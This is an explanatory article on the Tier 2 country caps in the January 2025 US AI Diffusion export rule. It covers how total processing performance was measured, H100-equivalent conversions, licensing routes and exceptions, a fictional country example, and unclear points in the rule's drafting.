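# Country caps on AI chips for Tier 2 nations under the January 2025 US diffusion rule

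## What the rule was and where the country caps fitted

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion rule, was a US export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. With some exceptions, it required a US government licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. For most countries, it also limited how much computing power buyers could import under these licences from 2025 to 2027. This limit, the country cap, was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for each of these countries, about the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The caps never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally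 repealed the rule in November 2026.

The chips are processors for data centers, where thousands of them work together to train AI models or answer users' requests. The American company Nvidia designs the best known ones, and its H100 was the industry's usual standard of comparison when the rule came out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, defined by their technical characteristics. To sell a listed item to a destination that requires a licence, an exporter must apply to BIS and describe the goods, the quantity and the buyer. BIS usually announces in advance how it will judge applications. An applicant can expect approval under a "presumption of approval", unless something about the deal raises concern, and refusal under a "presumption of denial".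 BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let exporters make sales that meet published conditions without applying.

US export controls apply outside the United States. A company may need a US licence to ship a controlled chip from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new owner within the same country. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with US technology.

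### From China to the whole world

In October 2022, BIS imposed its first controls on AI chips as a class, aimed at China. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips there or to certain blacklisted companies, and BIS also restricted the machines that make such chips. BIS said it was concerned that Chinese forces could use the computing power to design weapons and that the security services could use it for mass surveillance.

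The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the second step a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It added a threshold for performance density (computing power relative to chip size) to the test for which chips needed a licence. A BIS summary described this as a way to preempt future workarounds. According to Mondaq's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the rule also extended the licence requirement to 40 more countries where BIS saw a heightened risk that chips would end up in China. Companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo needed a licence wherever they took delivery, which closed off the simplest way around the controls, buying through a subsidiary abroad.

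The 2023 rule brought in countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), when the Emirati technology company G42 wanted Nvidia chips, Washington granted some licences only after months of negotiation, by the end of which G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner. US officials liked this outcome but did not think they could repeat the process for every country and deal, so they wanted a standard procedure. In October 2024, BIS took a first step by letting data centers in countries that needed licences apply for advance approval as "validated end users".

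The third step was the Diffusion rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS now required a licence for advanced AI chips to every destination, with exceptions for cases it considered safe. One reason was that Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls did not cover. In 2022 and 2023, BIS had also been worried about even small numbers of chips reaching particular places. By 2025 its concern had shifted to large numbers of chips gathering almost anywhere outside a circle of close allies, because training the most advanced AI models requires very large clusters. Unlike a ban on sales to China, a rule that allows a country some chips, but fewer than it would need for the most advanced models, has to specify how many are too many. The country caps were one of the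 places where BIS set such a limit.

The other half of the rule required a licence for the model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most powerful unpublished AI models. This requirement did not affect how the caps worked.

### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could generally keep buying chips for use there without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to firms from outside the group without permission. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and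 North Korea, where BIS kept its strict existing controls. Tier 2 was the rest of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brazil. Only Tier 2 countries had a country cap.

BIS gave two criteria for the favoured list. The government had to have measures in place against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its partners. Being an ally was not itself a criterion, and the omissions caused surprise. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted the absence of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members and strong supporters of US security policy, and of Greece and Portugal. It argued that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and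 enforcement mirrored the American system, and doubted that some otherwise dependable allies met that standard. For other Tier 2 members, it cited India's legacy of nonalignment, Switzerland's neutrality and the Gulf states' position outside Western intelligence sharing.

The rule's effect on Tier 2 countries depended on the controls they already faced. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed a licence since 2023, so the rule partly eased their access by exempting small purchases from licensing and providing a published procedure for larger ones. The earlier licence requirement had not covered Malaysia and Singapore, so for buyers there the rule was a new restriction.

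BIS considered both where the data center was and where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore faced the same restrictions as a buyer in China, while an American cloud company building in Malaysia had an option that a Malaysian company lacked.

### Three routes to chips

A buyer could get AI chips for a data center in a Tier 2 country through an exception for small orders, through validated status, or under an ordinary licence. (Separate exceptions covered chips passing through factories and chips not meant for data centers.) The country cap applied only to ordinary licences.

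The low-volume exception allowed any one recipient to take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The recipient had to certify that it was still under its annual limit, and the exporter had to pass that certificate to BIS and sell directly rather than through a distributor. These chips did not count against the country's cap. The White House said in its summary of the rule that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell into this category, and it named universities, medical institutions and research organizations as typical buyers. Because that claim was about the number of orders, it does not show what share of the chips went to the few buyers with very large orders, who were the ones BIS had in mind.

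Validated status was meant for them. The owner of the chips applied once, went through a review by several government departments and accepted detailed security conditions, after which it could receive chips without asking for a licence each time. The status came in two forms:

- A company based in the United States or another Tier 1 country could become a *universal* validated end user and build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. Its limits were shares of its own worldwide computing power: no more than 25% outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States. For a large cloud company, the White House reckoned, 7% would probably come to hundreds of thousands of chips.
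- Any company from outside Tier 3, including one based in Tier 2, could apply to become a *national* validated end user, with approval for one country at a time. Its limit rose by stages, to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027.

The second of these figures is more than six times the country cap, and it applied to each company separately. Several national validated end users could operate in the same country, and their chips did not count toward its cap. The Carnegie Endowment saw this as a deliberate incentive for companies to adopt American security standards in order to escape the cap. CSIS expected applying for this status to be harder for Tier 2 companies than for the big American cloud companies, which already had much of the necessary security and compliance systems in place, and hardest for firms whose data centers relied on Chinese equipment.

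Buyers that wanted more chips than the low-volume exception allowed and did not have validated status needed an ordinary licence. BIS would review their applications under a presumption of approval until the chips it had licensed for the country reached 790 million TPP. After that, its policy was to refuse. The US could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if that country's government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

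Whether chips counted against a country's cap depended on the route the buyer used. In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian university that wanted 500 H100s would have used the low-volume exception, which didn't count against Brazil's cap. An Indian company without validated status that wanted 10,000 would have needed a licence, and its order would have used about a fifth of India's cap through 2027. An American cloud company with universal status could have put 50,000 H100s into Malaysia, as many as the country's entire cap, without using any of that cap, provided the company stayed within its 7% limit.

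The cap of 50,000 H100s limited what a particular class of buyers in a Tier 2 country could have between them, not what the whole country could have. The pressure on a cap therefore depended heavily on who was building the country's data centers. CSIS judged the rule likely to hurt Tier 2 countries with many large data centers on the way, especially where the capacity was not meant for the big American cloud companies. The Carnegie Endowment expected limited effects on most other countries, since few had both the ambition and the means to build at that scale.

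### Timeline

The Diffusion rule was an interim final rule, meaning that it took legal force before the agency collected public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it effective at once but gave exporters four months before they had to comply, so that companies could study it and respond. The administration changed during those four months. BIS has since stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it never enforced the rule. No country used up its cap, and no buyer lost an order because of one. All claims by analysts, companies or governments about the caps' effects are therefore projections that compare the unenforced limits with plans, forecasts or purchases.

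- **13 January 2025:** The White House releases the rule, which formally takes effect the same day.
- **15 January 2025:** The rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
- **13 May 2025:** In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department says that it will repeal the rule and that its officials will not enforce it in the meantime.
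- **15 May 2025:** The date from which exporters would have had to comply.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect and formally repeals the Diffusion rule, apart from a few provisions that, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, concern chip manufacturing and the reach of US controls over foreign-made chips.

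## How the caps were measured

BIS set the country cap in units of total processing performance, so the familiar figure of 50,000 H100s is a conversion. Analysts' conversions in early 2025 ranged from 25,000 to 50,000 H100s for the same cap, and came to far fewer chips when they used newer chip models. Most of the disagreement comes from which of a chip's several advertised speeds the analysts put into the formula.

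### The formula

Training or running an AI model consists largely of one simple step, repeated trillions of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP measures how fast a chip can do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the formula in the technical notes to 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on its list of controlled goods:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers by convention count each step as two operations. Speeds advertised on datasheets, in trillions of operations per second, already include this doubling, so readers can multiply them directly by the bit length.

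The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and a typical AI chip does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying operations per second by the bit length gives such a chip the same TPP at either length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

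Under the notes, a chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any bit length. The calculation must use the chip's speed on "dense" calculations, in which it works through every number. Chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, usually twice as high, which a chip can reach only when it can skip some of the numbers.

TPP also determined whether a chip counted against the cap. A data-center chip counted if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, leaving out parts made with older transistor designs. Without the density test, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from many small, advanced chips, each with a TPP under 4,800.

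Chips below this line did not count toward the cap. One was Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the US limits. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) pointed out in *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, that a Tier 2 country could import H20s without using any of its cap. For chips above the line, exporters had to add up the TPP of every chip in an order, so a server with eight H100s would have counted as eight chips.

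### From TPP to 50,000 H100s

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity. The dense speed is half of that, 989.5 trillion, which gives:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 chips

The figure of 49,901 H100s given in many reports comes from *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It multiplies the H100's dense 8-bit speed, 1,978.9 trillion operations per second, by 8 to get 15,831 per chip, then divides the cap by that number. The RAND Corporation got 49,874 because it rounded the 16-bit speed to 990 trillion.

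The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the official figure as 50,000 chips. BIS probably started from that number. Its separate allowances for national validated end users are all exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, corresponding to 40,000 chips in early 2025, 60,000 in the next quarter and so on. At 15,825 TPP each, 50,000 chips come to 791.25 million TPP, which BIS seems to have rounded down to 790 million.

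A larger disagreement was over whether to calculate TPP from a chip's dense or sparse speed. A BIS technical note specifies the dense speed for chips with both, which gives a cap of about 49,900 H100s. *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, criticized RAND for using that speed. BIS tells exporters in the preceding note to assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, and IDSA took this to mean the sparse one. That doubles the H100's TPP to 31,664 and halves the cap to about 24,950 chips. IDSA's objection to an article in *The Diplomat* was better founded. The article had equated the cap with 50,000 A100s, but the A100 is an older and much slower chip.

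### The cap in later chips

Nvidia was replacing the H100 by the time the rule came out. Since newer chips are faster, fewer of them fit under a fixed TPP cap. CSIS calculated that the cap would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. It estimated that the number would fall to about 6,400 by 2027.

The table compares these counts with counts calculated from the dense speeds in Nvidia's specifications. "GB300" is strictly the name of a module with two AI processors and a general-purpose one, but analysts generally use it for a single AI processor. The table uses both "GB300" and "GB200" in this way.

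| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP | Chips under the cap | CSIS count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 49,900 | 50,000 |
| B200/GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 19,750 | 21,990 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 13,170 | 13,190 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 5,640 | 6,370 (unnamed chip of 2027) |

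CSIS's GB300 figure is slightly higher than the 13,166 of Patel and colleagues because CSIS started from a round 50,000 H100s. The gap for the B200 is wider. CSIS's count implies a TPP of 36,000, which matches the 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. But the same comparison lists a 4-bit speed of 10,000 trillion, which gives 40,000, and TPP is based on the highest value. Nvidia's specification for its GB200 rack also works out at 40,000 per processor. On these figures, CSIS's count was about a tenth too high.

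CSIS had no actual chip to use for 2027, so it divided the GB300 count by about 2.07. That is two years of growth if chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, a rate estimated by the research group Epoch AI. CSIS warned that Nvidia's actual advances could be larger or smaller and come sooner or later. They came sooner, as Nvidia scheduled Rubin, the successor to the GB300, for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The speeds in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* give Rubin a TPP of 140,000, so the cap would have covered only about 5,640 of them. Nvidia also advertises a higher 4-bit speed for running models, 50,000 trillion operations per second. If BIS had used that speed, the cap would have covered 3,950.

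### Did the cap shrink?

A country's cap allowed the same total computing power, as BIS measured it, whether the country bought H100s or GB300s. It could have bought 49,900 H100s or 13,170 GB300s, almost three quarters fewer, because each GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100. CSIS concluded from its figures that a cap which looked generous would quickly become more restrictive. Patel and colleagues described the effect more accurately when they wrote that the rule froze a country's available computing power in time.

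The cap would have shrunk relative to what leading AI companies were building. BIS expected the largest clusters to keep growing, so it let the allowance for a national validated end user rise while the country cap stayed fixed. In the first quarter of 2025, a country's whole cap was about 25% larger than one such company's allowance, but by the next quarter the allowance was larger. Patel and colleagues noted that a single cloud company could use up a country's entire cap by building one cluster of 13,000 GB300s for roughly $1 billion. CSIS was therefore right that a fixed cap would become tighter for ambitious buyers, though it would not have reduced what a country could already do with its chips.

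The cap did get smaller in one sense, because of the rule about taking the highest TPP. On the H100 and the GB200, each halving of the bit length doubles the speed, so every bit length gives the same TPP. But Nvidia's technical description of the GB300 gives a dense 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second and an 8-bit speed of only 5,000 trillion, which makes the TPP 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. Nvidia's specification for the full GB300 rack agrees on the 4-bit speed, with 1,080,000 trillion operations per second for 72 processors. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are the same as on the GB200 and that Nvidia improved the 4-bit speed and memory.

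The GB300's 4-bit speed therefore sets its TPP. If only 16-bit speed had counted, the cap would have covered 19,750 GB300s instead of 13,170. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would have had a third less 16-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s or GB200s. With Rubin chips, the reduction would have been more than half.

Whether that would have hurt buyers depends on their work. The comparison reverses at 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so its fastest option is 8 bits. A buyer who filled the cap with GB300s could do twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as one who filled it with H100s could do at 8. Nvidia recommends its 4-bit format for running models and reports that it often lowers accuracy by less than about one percentage point compared with 8-bit. Newer chips would thus have been better for serving models to users, and older ones for work that needed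 16-bit precision, such as scientific work or some kinds of training.

Better software would also have let a country do more with the same TPP. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, a comparable model. Goujon and colleagues attributed the low cost of running R1 largely to its efficient design, though DeepSeek probably also accepted a much thinner profit margin. They expected leading developers to use such savings to build bigger models rather than to buy fewer chips. If so, a capped country could have done more each year and still fallen further behind.

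### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak speed, which is higher than its real speed. Patel and colleagues put the best sustained speed of an H100 more than 25% below the advertised speed. They thought export controls might persuade chipmakers to stop inflating their figures, since publishing a lower speed would let them sell more chips under the same limit. IDSA expected the same.

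More important, TPP covers only arithmetic. A chip also has to hold the model in memory, fetch numbers from it and exchange results with other chips. In training, the chips process a lot of text at once, so they can use each number they fetch in many multiplications, and arithmetic speed is often the main limit. When a model answers a user, it produces text piece by piece, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. They can use each read to serve many users at once, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

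The H200 is an upgraded H100. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives it a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, so a country could have bought as many H200s as H100s under its cap. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it 43% faster, which makes it clearly the better chip for running large models.

Filling the whole cap with one type of chip would have given a country these totals, based on Nvidia's specifications:

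| Chip | Number under the cap | Total memory (petabytes) | Total memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 4.0 | 167 |
| H200 | 49,900 | 7.0 | 240 |
| GB200 | 19,750 | 3.8 | 158 |
| GB300 | 13,170 | 3.8 | 105 |
| Rubin | 5,640 | 1.6 | 124 |

Newer chips are a better use of a cap than their memory alone suggests, because of their networking and software. Nvidia links 72 GB300s into one system, with connections between chips twice as fast as the H100's, which makes it easier to spread a large model over many of them. Nvidia also doubled the speed at which the GB300 calculates exponentials, a step that models use heavily when processing long texts, and neither change adds to TPP.

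Nvidia projects that a GB300 rack will produce about five times as much output per megawatt as H100 systems, while TPP per watt only about doubles, based on the chips' maximum power ratings. If Nvidia is even roughly right, a given amount of TPP in GB300s would produce considerably more output when running models than the same amount in H100s, despite the lower total bandwidth. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the projection comes from the manufacturer and compares the new chip at 4 bits with the old one at 8. But the general conclusion is consistent with Nvidia's priorities. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that for AI agents, the company now cares more about output per watt and response time than about raw operations per second.

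BIS knew about these other factors. Elsewhere in the Diffusion rule, it asked exporters of certain less powerful chips to China to report the chips' memory bandwidth and whether the buyer would combine them into a cluster. A later US rule on sales to China paired a TPP limit of 21,000 per chip with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS used TPP alone for the country caps. A single number is easy to add up across chips and manufacturers, and TPP works best as a measure for training, which was BIS's main concern. It is less suited to the customers the White House expected the capped chips to serve, such as foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Most of them would have run models rather than trained them.

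## How chips were counted against a cap

BIS planned to count chips against a country's cap when it licensed them, adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of all chips licensed for that country from 2025 on.

### From purchase order to licence

If a telecom company in a Tier 2 country wanted 20,000 H100s for its data center and did not have validated status, its supplier would have needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required every licence application to include a purchase order, or an equally firm contract, for the actual number of chips. The contract could depend on BIS granting the licence. The requirement made it hard for suppliers to claim part of a country's cap for customers they had yet to find.

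The supplier would then have worked out the order's total TPP. At 15,832 TPP per chip, 20,000 H100s come to 316.6 million, or 40% of the cap. A supplier with orders from two capped countries had to file a separate application for each, which let BIS add each order to the right country's total.

The presumption of approval would have applied while the country had room left under its cap. Once the cap was full, BIS would have switched to a "policy of denial". ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, describes this as a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome. The regulation's wording is stricter, and *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, interprets it to mean that BIS would simply refuse.

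If BIS approved the application, it would generally license no more chips than the purchase order listed, according to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. The licence would normally have lasted one year, compared with four years for most exports. A supplier that needed longer could ask for more time in the application or request an extension later.

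The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then have added the order to the country's running total and published the new figure. BIS set up a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its website, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), to show each country's cap and the TPP licensed so far. Exporters could have checked it before negotiating a sale, but they would have seen only totals, not buyers' names or competitors' pending applications.

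### One total for three years

BIS set no yearly limit within the three-year cap. Spread evenly, the cap would have come to about 16,600 H100s a year, but a country could have used it up in the first few months. CSIS warned that it could then import no more chips until after 2027. This applied only to chips under ordinary licences, since the exempt routes would have stayed open. BIS set no caps for later years and planned to review the figures annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

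Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward a country's cap, so a country that had bought heavily in 2023 and 2024 would still have had its full cap.

BIS also intended to restore room under the cap when a country lost chips. In the rule's preamble, the explanation before the regulatory text, it wrote that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". If 5% of the chips under a full cap had failed, the country could have bought about 2,500 more H100s.

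Resale is an odd item on this list, because a chip may stay in the country when its owner sells it. It is probably there because the new owner would often have needed a licence too. BIS would have counted the chip again under that licence, so the same chip would have counted twice against the cap unless BIS removed the earlier entry.

It is less clear that BIS could have applied this policy. The allowance for lost chips under the country caps appears only in the preamble, whereas BIS wrote the allowance for national validated end users into the regulatory text, which is the part with legal force. Validated end users also had to report their losses twice a year, but BIS did not require this of buyers with ordinary licences. Unless it made reporting a condition of each licence, which it could have done, BIS would have had no regular way to learn how much room to give back.

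### Chips that did not count

Unlike the cap, the low-volume exception renewed every calendar year, so one buyer could import 80.7 million TPP over three years, or about 5,100 H100s. Ten unrelated buyers using the exception in full over those three years would have imported 807 million TPP, which is more than the country cap, and none of it would have counted against the cap. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping about 200 or more H100s at once, and buyers had to notify it when they reached their yearly limit.

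A separate exception covered private companies that developed, produced or stored the chips, if the final customers were outside Tier 3. Without this exception, a country with large server factories could have used up its cap on chips that were only passing through. The companies could not use these chips to train AI models, and they had to record how many entered and left each facility, updating the records at least every six months. Companies under government control could not use the exception.

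A universal validated end user could put up to 7% of its chips in any one Tier 2 country. It would have needed about 713,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for that share to equal the country's cap. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that each company would concentrate on three large markets such as India and Brazil. Using the full 7% in each would take up 21%, leaving only 4% for all other Tier 2 countries under the overall limit of 25%. If companies wanted to use their full allowance abroad, buyers in smaller countries would therefore have had to rely more on the cap.

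For national validated end users, BIS set a fixed amount per company in each country:

| Period | Allowance (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 2.4 |
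| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 3.4 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 4.4 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 6.4 |

These figures are running totals. A company that already had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could have added only 20,000 in the next quarter, bringing its total to 120,000. Three such companies could have held 960,000 H100-equivalents in one country in 2027, on top of the country's own cap.

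### An invented country from 2025 to 2027

The table below shows purchases in Ruritania, a fictional Tier 2 country. In this example, BIS enforces the rule from May 2025 and leaves the cap at 790 million TPP.

| Date | Buyer and order | Route | Result | Cap used (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | University, 500 H100s | Low-volume exception | Needs no licence | 0 |
| September 2025 | Local telecom company, 20,000 H100s | Ordinary licence | BIS approves | 316.6 |
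| December 2025 | American cloud company, 60,000 H100s | Universal validated end user | Needs no individual licence | 316.6 |
| March 2026 | State-owned AI company, 5,000 GB300s | Ordinary licence | BIS approves | 616.6 |
| June 2026 | Private server factory, 30,000 H100s for export | Manufacturing exception | Needs no licence | 616.6 |
| September 2026 | Bank, 8,000 H100s | Ordinary licence | BIS approves | 743.3 |
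| January 2027 | Start-up, 5,000 H100s | Ordinary licence | Cuts its order to 2,900; BIS approves | 789.2 |
| April 2027 | Hospital group, 3,000 H100s | Ordinary licence | BIS refuses; the group buys 1,699 under the low-volume exception | 789.2 |
| July 2027 | Telecom company, 30,000 more H100s | National validated end user | Needs no individual licence | 789.2 |

Excluding the factory's chips, Ruritania imports about 2.25 billion TPP in this example. That is nearly three times its cap, but only about a third of those imports count against it. The American cloud company alone brings in more than the cap, and to do so, it needs at least 857,000 H100-equivalents worldwide.

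The start-up is the first buyer to run into the cap. Its order for 5,000 chips totals 79.2 million TPP, but only 46.7 million is left, enough for about 2,950 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain how it would handle an order that exceeded the cap. The regulation set a presumption of approval "up to" the cap, which could mean refusing the whole order or licensing part of it. The press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) instead described a presumption of approval until the country's total "exceeds" its allocation. On that wording, BIS might have approved all 5,000 chips, because Ruritania had not yet exceeded its cap when the start-up applied. The start-up avoids the question by ordering fewer chips.

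The hospital group applies three months later and finds the cap nearly full. It can buy only 1,699 H100s under the exception in 2027 and has to wait until January 2028 to buy the other 1,301.

The telecom company takes 40% of the cap in 2025, then qualifies as a national validated end user and gets its own, much larger allowance. In an example on the BIS website, a "company ABC" without validated status uses up its host country's cap, but once it becomes a national validated end user, it has a separate allowance that does not count against the cap. BIS did not explain whether the chips ABC had already bought would also come off the cap. If they did, Ruritania would regain 316.6 million TPP, more than enough for the hospital group. But the regulation called for adding up everything BIS had licensed since 2025, which suggests that those chips would have stayed on the count.

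### Unclear points in the drafting

BIS gave two starting dates for the count, 13 January 2025 (the day the rule took effect) in the preamble and 1 January on its website. The regulatory text fits the website's date better, since it excludes only chips exported before 2025. The difference would have mattered little, because only countries that already needed licences, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could have received licensed chips in those twelve days.

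It mattered more how BIS would count shipments over the following four months, when exporters did not yet have to comply. A supplier could still ship chips to Malaysia without a licence until 15 May. In the preamble, BIS wrote that it would count "exports and reexports" from January, which would include these shipments. Under the regulatory text, it would count only what it had licensed. Malaysian buyers could then have stocked up until May without using any of their country's cap, while licences for the UAE in the same months would have counted. The regulatory text's reading is more likely, because BIS planned to count from the purchase orders in licence applications and would have had none for unlicensed shipments.

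BIS was also inconsistent about when a chip started to count. The regulation describes the cap as a "cumulative installed base", which normally refers to equipment already in place. In the next sentence, however, BIS adds up the chips it had "licensed", and in the press release it adds up those "exported or reexported". For the telecom company's 20,000 H100s, licensing, export and installation could be months apart, so the choice of date might decide whether the next applicant got a licence. The word "licensed" should carry the most weight because it is in the regulatory text and describes the calculation itself. "Installed base" was then probably meant to make clear that a country did not get a fresh 790 million each year. BIS did not explain what would happen if a licence expired before the supplier had shipped the chips, though it would have been sensible to take them off the count.

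BIS counts TPP "cumulatively beginning in 2025" in the regulation, and in the preamble it describes 790 million TPP as the maximum for the entire period. Elsewhere in the preamble, however, BIS wrote that it would total the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". Taken literally, this would restart the count every January and allow a country 2.37 billion TPP over three years. That reading is hard to defend given the other two passages, and the phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

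The hardest question is whether chips counted against the cap when the buyer was from a Tier 1 country but did not have validated status. For example, a French cloud company might have wanted to build a data center in a Tier 2 country before BIS had approved it as a universal validated end user. Two clauses of the regulation covered its application. One gave a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in a Tier 1 country and did not mention a cap. The other applied the cap to exports to any country outside Tier 1.

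Whether BIS would have refused the French company once the cap was full is a separate question from whether the company's chips would have counted against the cap. The evidence suggests that BIS would not have refused it. In the preamble, BIS applied the caps to buyers headquartered outside Tier 1, and Perkins Coie also read the rule as giving Tier 1 companies a presumption of approval wherever they built. The White House, however, described the cap as covering buyers without validated status "located outside of close allies", which would include the French company's site.

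Its chips would probably have counted, though, because BIS was to add up the TPP licensed "to each destination", with no exception based on where the buyer was headquartered. In the example of company ABC, any licensed chips count against the host country.

Under these readings, the French company could have used up much of Ruritania's cap and then kept receiving licences after BIS started refusing local companies. It could also have avoided the 7% and 25% limits by never seeking validated status, unless BIS stopped it when reviewing each application. BIS is unlikely to have wanted either outcome, and would have had to clarify the text before a cap filled up.

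### First come, first served

BIS had no procedure for choosing between buyers in the same country. It did not reserve part of the cap for hospitals or universities, limit how much one buyer could take, or give the host government a say in who received licences. Who got chips would therefore have depended largely on the order in which companies applied.

This gave buyers a reason to order early, even if they would not need the chips until 2027. The purchase order requirement and the one-year licences discouraged hoarding, since a buyer had to commit to the purchase and normally take delivery within a year. But they favoured companies that had money and a finished building in 2025 over those whose plans took longer. The public dashboard might have added to the rush by letting buyers see how much of the cap was left as it shrank.

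ArentFox Schiff objected to giving India and the Solomon Islands the same cap, which it expected to be a "compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS". The administrative objection is weak, because one figure is easier to apply than separate figures for about 150 countries. The uniform cap would have had a greater effect on competition between buyers. Few buyers in the Solomon Islands would have wanted a share of 50,000 H100s, whereas many large companies in India might have competed for the same number.

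The best defence of the system is that BIS meant the caps to encourage companies to qualify for validated status, as it wrote in the preamble. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* likewise gives Tier 2 buyers with large needs the options of working with a universal validated end user or becoming a national one. A company with its own allowance would not have had to worry about competitors using up the cap, and every large buyer that left the ordinary licensing system would have freed up room under the cap for the others.

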